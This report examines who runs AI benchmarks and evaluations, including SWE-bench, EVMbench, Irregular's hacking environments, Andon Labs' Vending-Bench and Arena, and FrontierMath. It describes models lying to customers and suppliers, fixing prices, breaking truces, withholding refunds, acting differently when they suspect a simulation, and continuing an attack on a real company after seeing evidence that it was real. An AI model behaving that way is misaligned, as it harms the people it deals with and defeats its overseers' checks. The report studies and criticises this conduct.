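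The text of OpenAI's EVMbench announcement gave scores only for exploiting flaws, and only for OpenAI's own models: 71.0% for GPT-5.3-Codex and 33.3% for the older GPT-5. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest at finding flaws, with 45.6%.

High exploit scores led some commentators to expect that AI would soon replace human auditors. Peng and colleagues tested this on 22 real thefts that took place after every model's release, so no model could have memorised them. None of the five agents' 110 attempts succeeded, although the best agent detected 65% of the flaws. This exploit test was much stricter than EVMbench's, because the agents received no hints and had to finish with a profit. Both results can therefore be right, and Peng and colleagues go too far in calling theirs a direct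 contradiction. Their links to BlockSec, a security company, also give them a commercial interest in the continued need for human auditors. But they are right that EVMbench's headline figure did not justify expecting AI to replace auditors soon.

Corrections can be hard to trace. When EVMbench appeared, The Decoder reported 120 flaws and an exploit score of 72%. OpenAI's announcement now gives 117 and 71.0%, with no explanation of the change. OpenAI may have been responding to OpenZeppelin, which disputed four tasks, though the number of flaws fell by three.

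OpenAI has stopped using SWE-bench Verified. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. If none of the 82 faulty tasks were solvable, a perfect model would score 83.6%, so there was little progress left to measure. OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the tasks in training. It had GPT-5 question one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details for some tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible, apparently with the help of information from training. OpenAI had warned in 2024 that models were likely to have seen tasks taken from public code.

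OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and urged other developers to do the same, but it could not withdraw the test. SWE-bench's original authors own its website, which still listed Verified in May 2026 and marked the results their team had run or checked.

The three projects compare as follows.

| Stage | SWE-bench Verified | PaperBench | EVMbench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing | OpenAI adopted an outside test | OpenAI, limited to papers whose authors would help | OpenAI and Paradigm |
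| Writing | SWE-bench's authors, from public code | OpenAI drafted; the papers' authors corrected | Mostly past audits, plus tasks from Tempo |
| Checking | 93 developers recruited by OpenAI | OpenAI's staff, then the papers' authors | Paradigm's specialists and automated agents |
| Environment and harness | OpenAI and SWE-bench's authors | OpenAI | Both partners claim the work |
| Running | OpenAI at launch, then anyone | OpenAI | OpenAI, then Peng and colleagues |
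| Scoring | Tests from the original projects | OpenAI's o3-mini | Programs, with a model judge for detection |
| Publishing | OpenAI with SWE-bench's authors | OpenAI | OpenAI and Paradigm |
| Repair or retirement | OpenAI withdrew its support; the authors still list it | OpenAI keeps a private held-out set | OpenAI now counts 117 flaws, down from 120 |

### When a ranked company declares a test broken

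When OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified, it recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a similar but harder test. In July 2026 it withdrew that recommendation. The best models' scores on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of those tasks are broken.

OpenAI based its estimate of 30% on two reviews of 286 tasks that an automatic filter had marked as suspicious. In the first, AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final decision; 200 were judged broken (27.4% of the benchmark). In the second, five software engineers reviewed each task, and this review found 249 broken (34.1%). Unlike the Verified audit, this one looked for lax tests as well as strict ones, and human reviewers named lax tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks.

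Models can still pass some broken tasks, however. A score of 80.3% is 587 tasks. If 200 are broken, only 531 are sound, so the best model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Lax tests explain some of these passes, but the agents found only about 30 tasks with that fault. The model must have passed at least 26 others despite a fault that should have made them harder, perhaps by guessing the hidden requirement or remembering the original code. A score may therefore be too high or too low, and nobody can correct it by adding 30 points.

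OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro before auditing it for faulty tasks. In February it had checked the test for contamination and found less than in SWE-bench Verified. It would have been better to check for faulty tasks before recommending the test, because a company with OpenAI's influence can move a whole industry to a new one.

There are good reasons to take OpenAI's verdict seriously. The company has the models, staff and money to examine hundreds of tasks closely, and it described its method and admitted its own mistake. It also gave up a test on which the best scores were high. But a developer whose models are ranked on a leaderboard has an interest in which tests stay in use. It loses little by dropping a test that is nearly saturated, and it could gain by dropping one on which a rival leads.

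Retiring outdated tests is usually the evaluators' job. Dave and colleagues list it alongside designing tests and publishing scores. In both SWE-bench cases, however, a developer made the announcement, and the one about SWE-bench Pro did not mention the benchmark's makers or any reply from them. Such an announcement is best treated as a serious complaint for the test's makers or another evaluator to check. Checking is much easier if the developer identifies every task it considers faulty, because anyone can then remove those tasks and rescore all the models. If the ranking stays the same, the dispute is less important than it seemed.

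OpenAI now wants to replace the test with new tasks that experienced developers write specifically for testing models. In February it gave GDPval, a set of professional tasks that experts write privately, as an example. Keeping tasks private limits contamination, but it would also prevent outsiders like OpenZeppelin from checking them for mistakes.

### Who is responsible when a test escapes

Faults in tasks and graders damage only the score, but a fault in the environment can damage other people's computers, as several did in 2026. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google reached real organisations during tests of hacking ability. All four cases involved Irregular, an outside evaluator.

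Irregular, a Tel Aviv start-up with about 35 employees, builds simulated computer networks that developers' AI models can attack without harming anyone. StartupCafe's *Un startup din Israel, în centrul incidentelor de securitate cibernetică*, a Romanian report that relays CNBC's coverage, says Irregular hosted the environment in which Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta tested their models. Some of these networks were connected to the public internet when they should not have been.

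Anthropic gave the most detailed account. After OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026), an article in the conservative American outlet The Blaze, reports that Anthropic found six runs in which models had compromised three organisations. One exercise used a fictional company that shared its name with a real one. Claude Opus 4.7 reached the real company in four runs, and each time it eventually saw evidence that the system was real but continued. Six runs is fewer than one in 20,000, but developers run so many tests that even rare failures can do harm.

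The companies mostly blamed the set-up. Anthropic said a "misunderstanding" with Irregular had left machines connected to the internet when the models had been told they had no access. OpenAI said somebody had configured the environment incorrectly. Irregular agreed that this was a configuration problem and stressed that no model had broken out of a properly sealed system. That distinction is important for judging what the models can do, but it is less reassuring about the people running the tests, since a wrong network setting is easier to prevent than a clever escape.

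Anthropic and Irregular both had chances to prevent or limit the harm. Irregular hosted the network and could have blocked or watched its outgoing traffic. Anthropic could have noticed the six runs sooner, since it had the records in which it later found them. It also trained a model that continued after seeing signs that its target was real. As StartupCafe pointed out, if real systems were outside the test, somebody should have monitored the traffic and stopped the experiment at once. That is true even though some specialists told reporters that critics had exaggerated the incidents, since the models were doing what their instructions required.

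Anthropic disclosed its three incidents at the end of July. Meta confirmed its own case in early August and said it had heard about it from Irregular. Google's case was the last to become public. Constantin (2026) reported in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* on September 19 that Irregular regarded all four cases as one issue and said it had told the four companies in late July.

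That timing makes Irregular's earlier silence harder to excuse. On August 7, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reported that Irregular had declined to say whether any clients besides Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were affected. By its own later account, Irregular had already told Google. It may have owed Google confidentiality, and an evaluator that reveals its clients' problems will lose clients. But that confidentiality also kept outsiders from learning how far the fault extended. Who notified the organisations attacked by the models, and when, is also much less clear than who notified the developers.

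Irregular published a report on August 14 explaining the fault and the changes it said it had made. It did not say how many tests had ended in an attack on a real system, but promised a technical document on how to isolate such tests. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, called the report heavy on "marketing spin" and objected that its wording made several break-ins sound like one. OpenAI and Anthropic said they would keep working with Irregular, which is understandable because few others offer this service. As a result, Irregular has suffered no obvious commercial harm.

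Liability was still unsettled when Martin wrote in August. An injured organisation might blame the evaluator for the open connection or the developer for the model that used it, and each could blame the other. Members of both parties in the United States Congress have introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to keep the ability to stop, limit or suspend their models. That ability would help only if someone noticed the problem in time. In Anthropic's cases, nobody appears to have understood what had happened until the company reviewed its records.

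## Andon Labs and Anthropic: from a simulated vending business to a real shop

Andon Labs began by building tests of dangerous abilities for AI laboratories such as Anthropic, according to *When AI Agents Run Businesses* (2026), a summary of an interview with the company's founders, Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson. The founders then wanted a public test of whether an AI agent could run a company. They chose a vending machine because it was probably the simplest business possible.

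### How Vending-Bench works

In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), an AI agent starts with $500 and a simulated vending machine with 12 slots, and pays a fee of $2 a day. The agent searches the web for popular products and wholesalers, then emails the wholesalers. The emails stay inside the simulation, and OpenAI's GPT-4o writes the replies using real information about each wholesaler. Goods arrive a few days after the agent orders them. The agent then instructs a second agent, which stands in for a human worker, to fill the machine, set the prices and collect the cash. Each action advances the simulated clock by five minutes to five hours.

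The simulation uses a formula to calculate what customers buy. GPT-4o estimates each product's usual price, usual daily sales and elasticity, which measures how quickly sales fall as the price rises. The program adjusts the result for the weather, the season, the day of the week and the variety on offer, then adds random noise. Suppose a drink costs the agent $1 and usually sells 10 bottles a day at $2. With an elasticity of −1.5, raising the price by 20% to $2.40 cuts sales by 30% to 7 bottles, and the daily profit falls from $10 to $9.80. With an elasticity of −1, sales fall only to 8 bottles and the profit rises to $11.20. Whether a price rise increases profit therefore depends on GPT-4o's estimate. The agent has to discover how the simulated market behaves, and a real market may behave differently.

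The harness is a simple loop. The agent sees only the last 30,000 tokens of its history, but it can save notes and look them up later. Backlund and Petersson kept the design simple partly because an elaborate harness might favour some models over others.

A run lasted 2,000 messages, or until the agent had failed to pay the daily fee for 10 days in a row. The score was the agent's net worth, counting its cash, the money still in the machine, and its unsold stock at wholesale prices. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,217.93 over five runs and OpenAI's o3-mini averaged $906.86. GPT-4o averaged $335.46, less than it would have had after doing nothing for a few weeks. One person who had never seen the task played for five hours and finished with $844.05. One attempt by one person is a very weak baseline, but it suggests that the task is not difficult.

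Claude's results varied widely, so its average does not represent a typical run. It increased its net worth in only three of the five runs, and its worst run ended at $476. The two unsuccessful runs must have ended between $476 and the starting $500, so the three successful ones averaged about $3,375. One more failed run would have lowered the average by nearly $600. In its shortest run, Claude told its helper to stock goods that had not yet arrived, failed to recover, and announced that the business had closed. When the $2 fee continued, it tried to contact the FBI.

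Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between these breakdowns and when the agent's memory filled up, so they concluded that limited memory was not the cause. They measured long-term coherence, their term for the ability to keep doing simple things sensibly for a long time. The results fit that description well, since the models could do each part of the job but still failed at the job as a whole.

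The scoring rule also mattered. In its most successful run, Claude kept ordering new products when it could have refilled the machine from storage, and ended up with a large stock. Only one of the ten runs by Claude and o3-mini, the two best models, finished with more than $500 in cash, so they would have appeared to lose money almost every time if Andon Labs had counted only cash.

### Vending-Bench 2 and its scores

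Andon Labs adopted that stricter rule in Vending-Bench 2, which counts only the money in the bank at the end of a simulated year. The headline score is the average of five runs, according to Epoch AI. The agent still starts with $500 and pays $2 a day, but the business is harder to run. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, a secondary summary of the rules, lists suppliers who quote unreasonable prices, deliver something other than what they promised or go out of business, as well as late deliveries and customers who want refunds. The agent must also pay for the text it generates. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

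Scores have nearly tripled since late 2025. The first two figures below come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, the next two from the newsletter article *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems*, and the last from the Japanese technology site TechFeed.

| Model | Developer | Reported | Average final balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | November 2025 | $3,838.74 |
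| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | November 2025 | $4,967.06 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | By February 2026 | $5,478.16 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | February 2026 | $8,017.59 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | July 2026 | $11,181.87 |

The benchmark is still far from saturated. Andon Labs has estimated that a good strategy could earn about $63,000 in the year, more than five times what Claude Opus 5 made.

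These averages are hard to compare without the results of the separate runs. Anthropic's card for Opus 4.5 gives useful settings, such as a limit of 8,192 reasoning tokens per turn, and explains that Anthropic switched off its own memory management because the benchmark has a built-in system. But it reports only the two balances, without the number of runs or their spread, and does not make clear which company ran the test. Suppose each model's balance varied between runs with a standard deviation of $1,500. Chance alone would then typically produce a gap of about $950 between two five-run averages, so the $1,128 gap between Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 would be weak evidence that Opus was better. Opus 4.6's lead of more than $2,500 over Gemini 3 Pro would be stronger evidence.

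*AutoVend* (2026), which presents a rival vending benchmark covering several sites, points out that a final balance also reveals little about why an agent succeeded or failed. Other researchers have built simulated supermarkets and online stores, and some trace gains and losses to particular actions. Andon Labs does something similar, though less formally, by reading its run records and publishing its findings. This practice became more important in 2026, when some agents with high balances turned out to have lied to get them.

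### Project Vend: who did what

In early 2025 the two companies tried the same idea with real products. Claude Sonnet 3.7, which they nicknamed Claudius, ran a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a small fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers over Slack.

Andon Labs' staff restocked the fridge, and Claudius had to pay them by the hour. They also answered its emails to wholesalers without telling it who they were, so the evaluator was both the agent's workforce and its supplier. Anthropic provided the model and the premises, and published the account. Its employees were the customers, and they began trying to make Claudius misbehave as soon as they could talk to it. Claudius refused requests for dangerous items.

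The shop lost money. Anthropic reported that Claudius ignored an offer of $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online, and for a time told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist. After an employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, Claudius bought many metal cubes and sold them at a loss. It also gave Anthropic staff a 25% discount. When a customer pointed out that nearly all its customers were Anthropic staff, Claudius announced that it would end the discounts, but it resumed them within days.

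On March 31, Claudius described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. The next day it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic could not explain what triggered this behavior, though it noted that Claudius had been misled about some of its circumstances, such as being told that it was using email when it was using Slack.

Anthropic thought better tools and instructions could fix many of these failures, and concluded that AI middle managers were "plausibly on the horizon". Anthropic sells AI models and so has a commercial interest in this forecast, but it described the failures in enough detail for readers to disagree.

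Andon Labs had installed seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and related businesses by the time it published its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). Six models had run them, and more than 500 people had used them. Total sales exceeded $14,000, but no agent had made a meaningful profit, even though Andon Labs' staff regularly intervened. The report describes the agents as "clearly not ready" to manage businesses by themselves. One agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4, sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000. Another customer posed as an Andon Labs employee on Slack and persuaded an agent to offer MacBooks for $5 each.

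Nobody received a $5 MacBook, because a person had to approve every purchase. This sensible precaution means the accounts show how the agents performed under supervision. Unsupervised agents would presumably have lost much more. Andon Labs also acknowledged that the test was less realistic because the machines were in offices full of people eager to trick the agents. Ordinary office workers might have been easier to deal with, although a dishonest customer with real money at stake could be worse.

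### The second phase

In December 2025, Anthropic published its account of a second phase. The shop had expanded to New York and London and had a second machine in San Francisco, and weeks with a negative profit margin had become rare. Anthropic credited Andon Labs with building the hardware and software and keeping the shelves stocked. Andon Labs had also bought a laser etching machine, which made it easier to sell engraved tungsten cubes at a profit.

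For the second phase, the companies replaced Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. They gave Claudius software to track customers and orders, a web browser, and a record of what it had paid for each item. They also instructed it to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Finally, they added a second agent to design merchandise and a third, named Seymour Cash, to act as chief executive.

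Anthropic considered the compulsory checks among the most effective changes, plausibly because Claudius had often lost money by naming a price before finding out the cost. The benefit of the chief executive, Seymour Cash, is more doubtful, and Anthropic suspected that the shop had become profitable in spite of it. After Seymour Cash arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and Claudius gave away half as many items. But Seymour Cash also tripled the number of refunds, doubled store credits, and approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them.

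Nobody can work out from these results how much each change helped, because the changes overlapped and Anthropic acknowledges that there was no clean break between the phases. Employees also grew tired of asking for discounts, so a drop in discounts might reflect a better model, better instructions, a stricter manager or fewer requests. Separating the effects of just five changes, each present or absent, would mean considering 32 combinations, and a single shop can try only a few of those in several months.

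A simulation is much better suited to testing the effect of a chief executive, because Andon Labs could run Vending-Bench many times with and without one while keeping the model and market the same. The real shop is better at revealing problems that nobody had thought to simulate. One Anthropic engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a fixed price, and both Claudius and Seymour Cash were ready to agree until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius offered a member of staff a security job at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage.

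Anthropic later lent the system to reporters at *The Wall Street Journal*, who also found ways to get free products. This was useful because these customers did not work for Anthropic. Overall, Anthropic concluded that the agents still needed a great deal of human help, and it suspected that their training to be helpful had made them too generous.

### Misconduct in the simulation

In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 set a record on Vending-Bench 2, partly by falsely telling a customer that it had paid a refund and by lying to suppliers about its past purchases. It also tried to coordinate prices with competitors. The leaderboard showed that it had earned $8,017.59, but readers had to see Andon Labs' notes to learn how.

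Much of the later evidence comes from Vending-Bench Arena, a version in which several agents run vending machines at the same location. Futurism reported that each agent has its own machine. The agents can email, trade with and pay one another, so they can cooperate or cheat. Results depend on the opponents, so a balance from one Arena round cannot be compared directly with one from another round or with a single-player score.

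Anthropic included some of this work in its own publications. Latent Space's *Reality*, the notes to a podcast with the founders, reports that Andon Labs was the only outside evaluator with its own section in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Andon Labs had found that this model, too, engaged in deceptive and power-seeking behavior. Publishing an outsider's unflattering results is a point in Anthropic's favor, because a company that wanted only publicity could have published just the balances.

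The instructions may have encouraged some of the misconduct. Third-party notes on the Mythos Preview card quote a prompt in which the agents were told that they were competing and that those earning too little would be shut down. Some pressure is reasonable in a test like this, and human managers also fear losing their jobs, but a company that wanted an honest shopkeeper would not normally give it these instructions. The results are therefore better evidence of what the models can be pushed into doing than of how often they would cheat an ordinary customer.

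Claude Opus 4.8 behaved better but earned less. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), published on May 28, reports none of the deception or power-seeking that the company had seen in Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often. In one run it considered whether other agents might report it for collusion, decided that the rules allowed collusion, and raised its main drink prices by about 34%.

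Most of the faults Andon Labs listed in Opus 4.8's performance have little to do with honesty. Opus 4.8 sent fraudulent suppliers roughly 30 times as much money as Opus 4.7, including more than $9,000 in one run for a worthless "membership". It accepted prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated. It often left its machine almost empty, and in Arena it charged more for a Coke than its competitors and refused to lower the price when sales stopped.

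Andon Labs suspected that too much reasoning was part of the cause. At the "Max" setting, which allows the longest reasoning, Opus 4.8 generated about five times as many reasoning tokens as Opus 4.7. These filled its memory, so the system had to condense its history more than twice as often, and useful details may have been lost. After this surprising result, Andon Labs tested Opus 4.8 at the lower "High" setting, where it did much better, though still worse than Opus 4.7. A single published score for Opus 4.8 could therefore have been misleading.

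The next model provides more evidence against a simple trade-off between honesty and profit. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), published 12 days later, reports that Claude Fable 5 returned to some of the earlier misconduct. It lied to a supplier about a competitor's cheaper offer, and planned to make a rival depend on it for stock so it could control the rival's prices. Dishonesty may help a capable model make money, but it did not make up for Fable 5's other weaknesses. The model earned less than Opus 4.7 at every reasoning setting, and finished behind both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 in Arena.

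Fable 5 was the only model to start a price-fixing agreement in the five Arena runs. Because five runs is a small sample, Andon Labs ran 24 more in other business simulations. Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of its 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If both models had the same tendency to collude, a difference at least this large would appear about one time in ten, so the result is suggestive and needs repeating. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more chances to collude, but the share of all its emails that were about coordinating prices was also more than twice as high.

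The agents often recognised that they were in a simulation. In one run, Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were not real. Opus 4.8 sometimes refused to collude, but apparently because it expected a penalty, whereas the older Sonnet 4.5 had given ethical reasons. This makes it hard to predict how the same models would behave with real customers. The results overstate the danger if a model cheats only simulated people, and understate it if a model behaves well only when it expects to be caught.

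### From findings to training

A developer can use an evaluator's findings in two different ways. After reading that Opus 4.6 lied about refunds, Anthropic could train later models to be more honest in general, and Vending-Bench would remain a fair test of those models. Anthropic could instead train a model on simulated shops like Andon Labs' own. The model's score and behavior would probably both improve, but much of the improvement might be limited to running simulated vending machines.

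Petersson has said that Andon Labs' findings played a small part in the development of Opus 4.8. The order of events is consistent with this, since Andon Labs reported deception in Opus 4.6 in February and found none in Opus 4.8 in May. But Anthropic also tests its models for deception and had many other reasons to train against it, so the dates would look much the same if Andon Labs had contributed nothing. Petersson also has an interest in presenting his company's work as influential, although his claim is modest.

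He also listed weak resistance to adversarial agents among the model's failings, which fits its losses to fraudulent suppliers. This explanation and the one about memory can both be right, because a model that is easily deceived will lose money to fraud, and will lose more if it has no memory of earlier frauds.

Fable 5's misconduct shows that any improvement did not carry over reliably to the next model Andon Labs tested. The findings may still have affected Opus 4.8, since its training may have differed from Fable 5's. Andon Labs' explanation is that models learn bad behavior when their training rewards it, and then find ways to justify it. This hypothesis is reasonable, but Andon Labs observed only the finished models. It would need to compare versions trained with different rewards to establish the cause.

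Anthropic's accounts of Project Vend provide a little evidence about training on business tasks. In the first, Anthropic suggested that developers might eventually reward models for sound business decisions during training. In the second, it said it had not specifically trained a model as a shopkeeper. That statement covers the models that ran the shop in 2025, so it doesn't show how Anthropic trained the models that Andon Labs tested in 2026.

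Backlund and Petersson built the benchmark partly because an AI that can acquire money could be dangerous. When they published the first version, they also warned that developers who trained their models to do well on such a test might create the ability it was meant to detect. They decided that the warning a test could provide was worth this risk. The decision was defensible, but rising scores are a reason for concern as well as a commercial success.

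### Opus 5: the system card and the Arena

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated July 24, calls it the company's "most aligned model to date" on an automated audit of its behavior. "Aligned" here means acting as its developer intends, including being honest and refusing to help with harm. TechFeed reported that Anthropic had also described Opus 5 as having the lowest rate of deceptive behavior among its recent models. But the card reports that Opus 5 surprisingly often answered confidently when it was unsure, and that it invented facts slightly more often than Opus 4.8.

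In an Arena round of the same date, Opus 5 competed with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The agents knew their competitors were AI systems but not which model was which, because they had human pseudonyms. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Andon Labs found that Opus 5 had invented competitors' quotes when bargaining with suppliers and had broken 11 truces with its rivals. GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. At one point, Opus 5 recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against it, but later made similar proposals.

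Breaking a price truce could be very profitable in Arena, because Andon Labs had designed the customers to choose the cheapest option almost every time. Reece (2026), a blogger quoting TechCrunch's report, describes how Sol persuaded the other two agents to sell drinks for at least $2.15, when all three were paying $1.50 per drink, then cut its own price to $2.14. Suppose 90 customers want a drink. If the three agents keep to $2.15 and share the customers equally, each earns $19.50. If one charges $2.14 and gets all the customers, it earns $57.60.

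The counts of broken truces (11, two and one) would be more informative alongside the number of truces each model joined. If Opus 5 had joined 40 truces and Sol only four, for example, Opus 5 would have broken 28% of its agreements and Sol half. Sol's behavior in the drinks episode also shows that a low count does not make a model trustworthy.

Opus 5 paid its customers a total of $8.54 in refunds across six Arena runs, while Sol paid $655, TechRepublic reported. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund requests would save money and tokens because there was no clear penalty. Paying as much as Sol would have lowered its balance by only about $108 per run. A year earlier, Claudius had been giving away tungsten cubes, although it was dealing with real colleagues and had no competitors.

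Anthropic's claim and Andon Labs' findings can both be true. Anthropic compared Opus 5 with earlier Claude models across many kinds of situations, while Andon Labs compared it with two other companies' models in one highly competitive market. A model could deceive people less often overall and still lie freely when competing for money. But a customer planning to let Opus 5 negotiate with suppliers would learn more from the Arena result than from the average of a broad audit. The two companies could narrow the disagreement by running the audit's older Claude models through the same Arena, with the same opponents and instructions.

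Unlike the Opus 4.5 card, the Opus 5 card has no separate section on Vending-Bench, so readers will find no heading for Andon Labs' results. This is only weak evidence that Anthropic wanted to avoid the subject, because Opus 5 also had the highest single-player score, which Anthropic could have used a section to advertise.

At least one press report confused the two tests. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) described the Arena contest between Opus 5, Sol and Kimi K3 but gave Opus 5's winning balance as $11,182. That figure matches Opus 5's average of $11,181.87 in Vending-Bench 2, where it ran its business without rival agents. In Arena, TechFeed put Sol first with about $7,400, Opus 5 second with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 third with about $3,200. The error makes it look as if the model that broke the most truces won, when it came second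 to one that broke fewer and paid far more in refunds.

### Money and the freedom to publish

In its two accounts of Project Vend, Anthropic does not mention a payment between the two companies or explain whether either could approve what the other published. Claudius paid Andon Labs an hourly fee, but this was one of the shop's expenses and does not show what Anthropic paid for the project, if anything. Both accounts are clear about who did the work, but readers would need the terms of the agreement to judge Andon Labs' independence.

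One concern is that AI laboratories are reportedly Andon Labs' main customers, and Anthropic was among the first. Another is that the timing of the Opus 5 round suggests Andon Labs had access to the model before its release, since several runs of a simulated year take many hours.

Andon Labs' record is reassuring, however. It reported that Opus 4.8 did worse than its predecessor, that Fable 5 returned to deception, and that Opus 5 broke more truces than either competitor. Andon Labs published these findings promptly and under its own name, although they were unwelcome to Anthropic, an important partner. The findings are better evidence of independence than a general promise, but they cannot show whether Andon Labs left anything out.

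Andon Labs also has a reason to look for strange or bad behavior. Stories about an AI that contacts the FBI or cheats its rivals by one cent bring a small start-up a lot of attention, and the company has a commercial product, Pion, that may benefit from the publicity. It could pick the most entertaining lines from records that run to millions of tokens. Andon Labs has published counts across all runs and comparisons with other companies' models, which help correct for this. Releasing complete records would help more, because outsiders could then look for the runs in which nothing went wrong.

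Andon Labs has since begun running its own businesses. In 2026, according to AI Engineer, it opened a café in Stockholm and a shop in San Francisco, where it signed a three-year lease and put an AI in charge of staffing, prices and stock. These businesses serve ordinary customers and do not depend on a developer's office. They could therefore provide evidence that Project Vend could not, if Andon Labs records how often its staff step in and publishes the accounts.

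## FrontierMath: who pays, who owns the problems and who may see them

More than 60 mathematicians wrote the 300 original problems that became FrontierMath. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, these problems, now called Tiers 1–3, range from undergraduate level to questions suitable for an advanced graduate student. Tier 4, added later, is research-level mathematics. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours. The model's answer is often a single whole number, so scoring is easy and lucky guesses are rare. However, a model could get a perfect score with just a list of the answers, so anyone judging a FrontierMath result needs to know who has that list.

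### The agreement with OpenAI

Epoch AI approached several possible funders before OpenAI provided the money and some technical expertise. OpenAI owns the 300 problems and has the solutions to all but a planned held-out set of 50, for which it would receive only the questions. Epoch AI may test any company's models and publish the results. But under terms it later described, it cannot show the problems to anyone else without OpenAI's written permission, and it also needed permission to publicly disclose OpenAI's involvement.

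These terms did not let OpenAI block a bad score, which is the most important protection for an outside evaluator. The secrecy clause was more harmful, because readers who did not know about OpenAI's role had no reason to ask what else was in the contract.

Meyer (2025), in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*, quoted Epoch AI as saying it had "a verbal agreement" that OpenAI would not train its models on the material. Outsiders cannot check the wording of that agreement, and a ban on training might not stop a company from using the problems to choose between versions of a model.

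The amount OpenAI paid is not public either. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists the amounts of the larger donations to the institute but not what its clients paid.

### How the funding became public

*FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) announced the benchmark on November 8, 2024. Epoch AI had already asked for permission to name OpenAI, but received it only in time for OpenAI's announcement of its o3 model on December 20. OpenAI reported that o3 had solved 25.2% of the problems, while no earlier model had solved more than 2%. The same day, Epoch AI added a sentence to its paper thanking OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark", as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. The sentence did not mention that OpenAI owned the problems or had access to them.

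In January 2025, one of Epoch AI's contractors complained on LessWrong, an online forum, that the mathematicians had not known about OpenAI's involvement. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, apologised. Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic of claims about AI progress, told Fortune that OpenAI's presentation of o3 had been "manipulative and disgraceful". Epoch AI then publicly clarified who owned the problems and who could see them.

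The critics objected that Epoch AI had withheld information from contributors, that one developer had privileged access, that OpenAI might have trained on the problems, and that outsiders could not check the o3 score. The evidence is much stronger for some of these charges than for others.

### What the contributors knew

Epoch AI has admitted that it was secretive with contributors. The mathematicians had signed agreements to keep the problems confidential, and The Decoder reported the contractor's claim that most of them expected only Epoch AI to use their work.

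Besiroglu initially said that the contract had prevented Epoch AI from disclosing the funding earlier. But Epoch AI later clarified that it had been free to tell contributors that an AI company was paying. The contract therefore explains why Epoch AI did not name OpenAI, but not why many contributors did not know that any AI company was involved. In June 2025, Epoch AI acknowledged that it had told only the contributors who asked.

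This failure denied the mathematicians a choice, though it did not make the problems any worse. Some might have refused to help an AI company measure its progress, or asked for a higher fee. OpenAI is partly responsible, since it controlled when its involvement could be made public. It does not appear to have explained why it wanted confidentiality. Besiroglu accepted that Epoch AI should have pushed harder for openness.

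### One developer with the answers

OpenAI's exclusive access is undisputed. AIChief's *AI benchmarking group faces criticism over OpenAI funding transparency*, a secondary report, relays a claim by Stanford mathematics doctoral student Carina Hong that the exclusivity had unsettled several contributors. Epoch AI replied that clients normally own the work they commission, and that the held-out set would allow independent tests.

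Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* later reported that OpenAI had all 290 of the unpublished problems in Tiers 1–3 and the solutions to 237 of them. It also had 28 of the 48 unpublished Tier 4 problems, with their solutions.

This access is an advantage even if a company never trains on the problems. OpenAI could run the benchmark whenever and with as much computing power as it wanted, while its rivals had to rely on Epoch AI's tests. The December 2024 comparison between 25.2% and 2% was uneven because no other company had been able to try its own best settings on the problems. Some might have beaten 2% if they had.

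### Whether OpenAI trained on the problems

There is no public evidence that OpenAI trained on FrontierMath. OpenAI had not answered Fortune's question about this when Meyer's article appeared, but Nat McAleese, who worked at the company, wrote on Twitter that it had not used the data to guide the development of o1 or o3 at all. Outsiders cannot verify his denial, which is broader than the verbal agreement because it also covers using the problems to choose between model versions.

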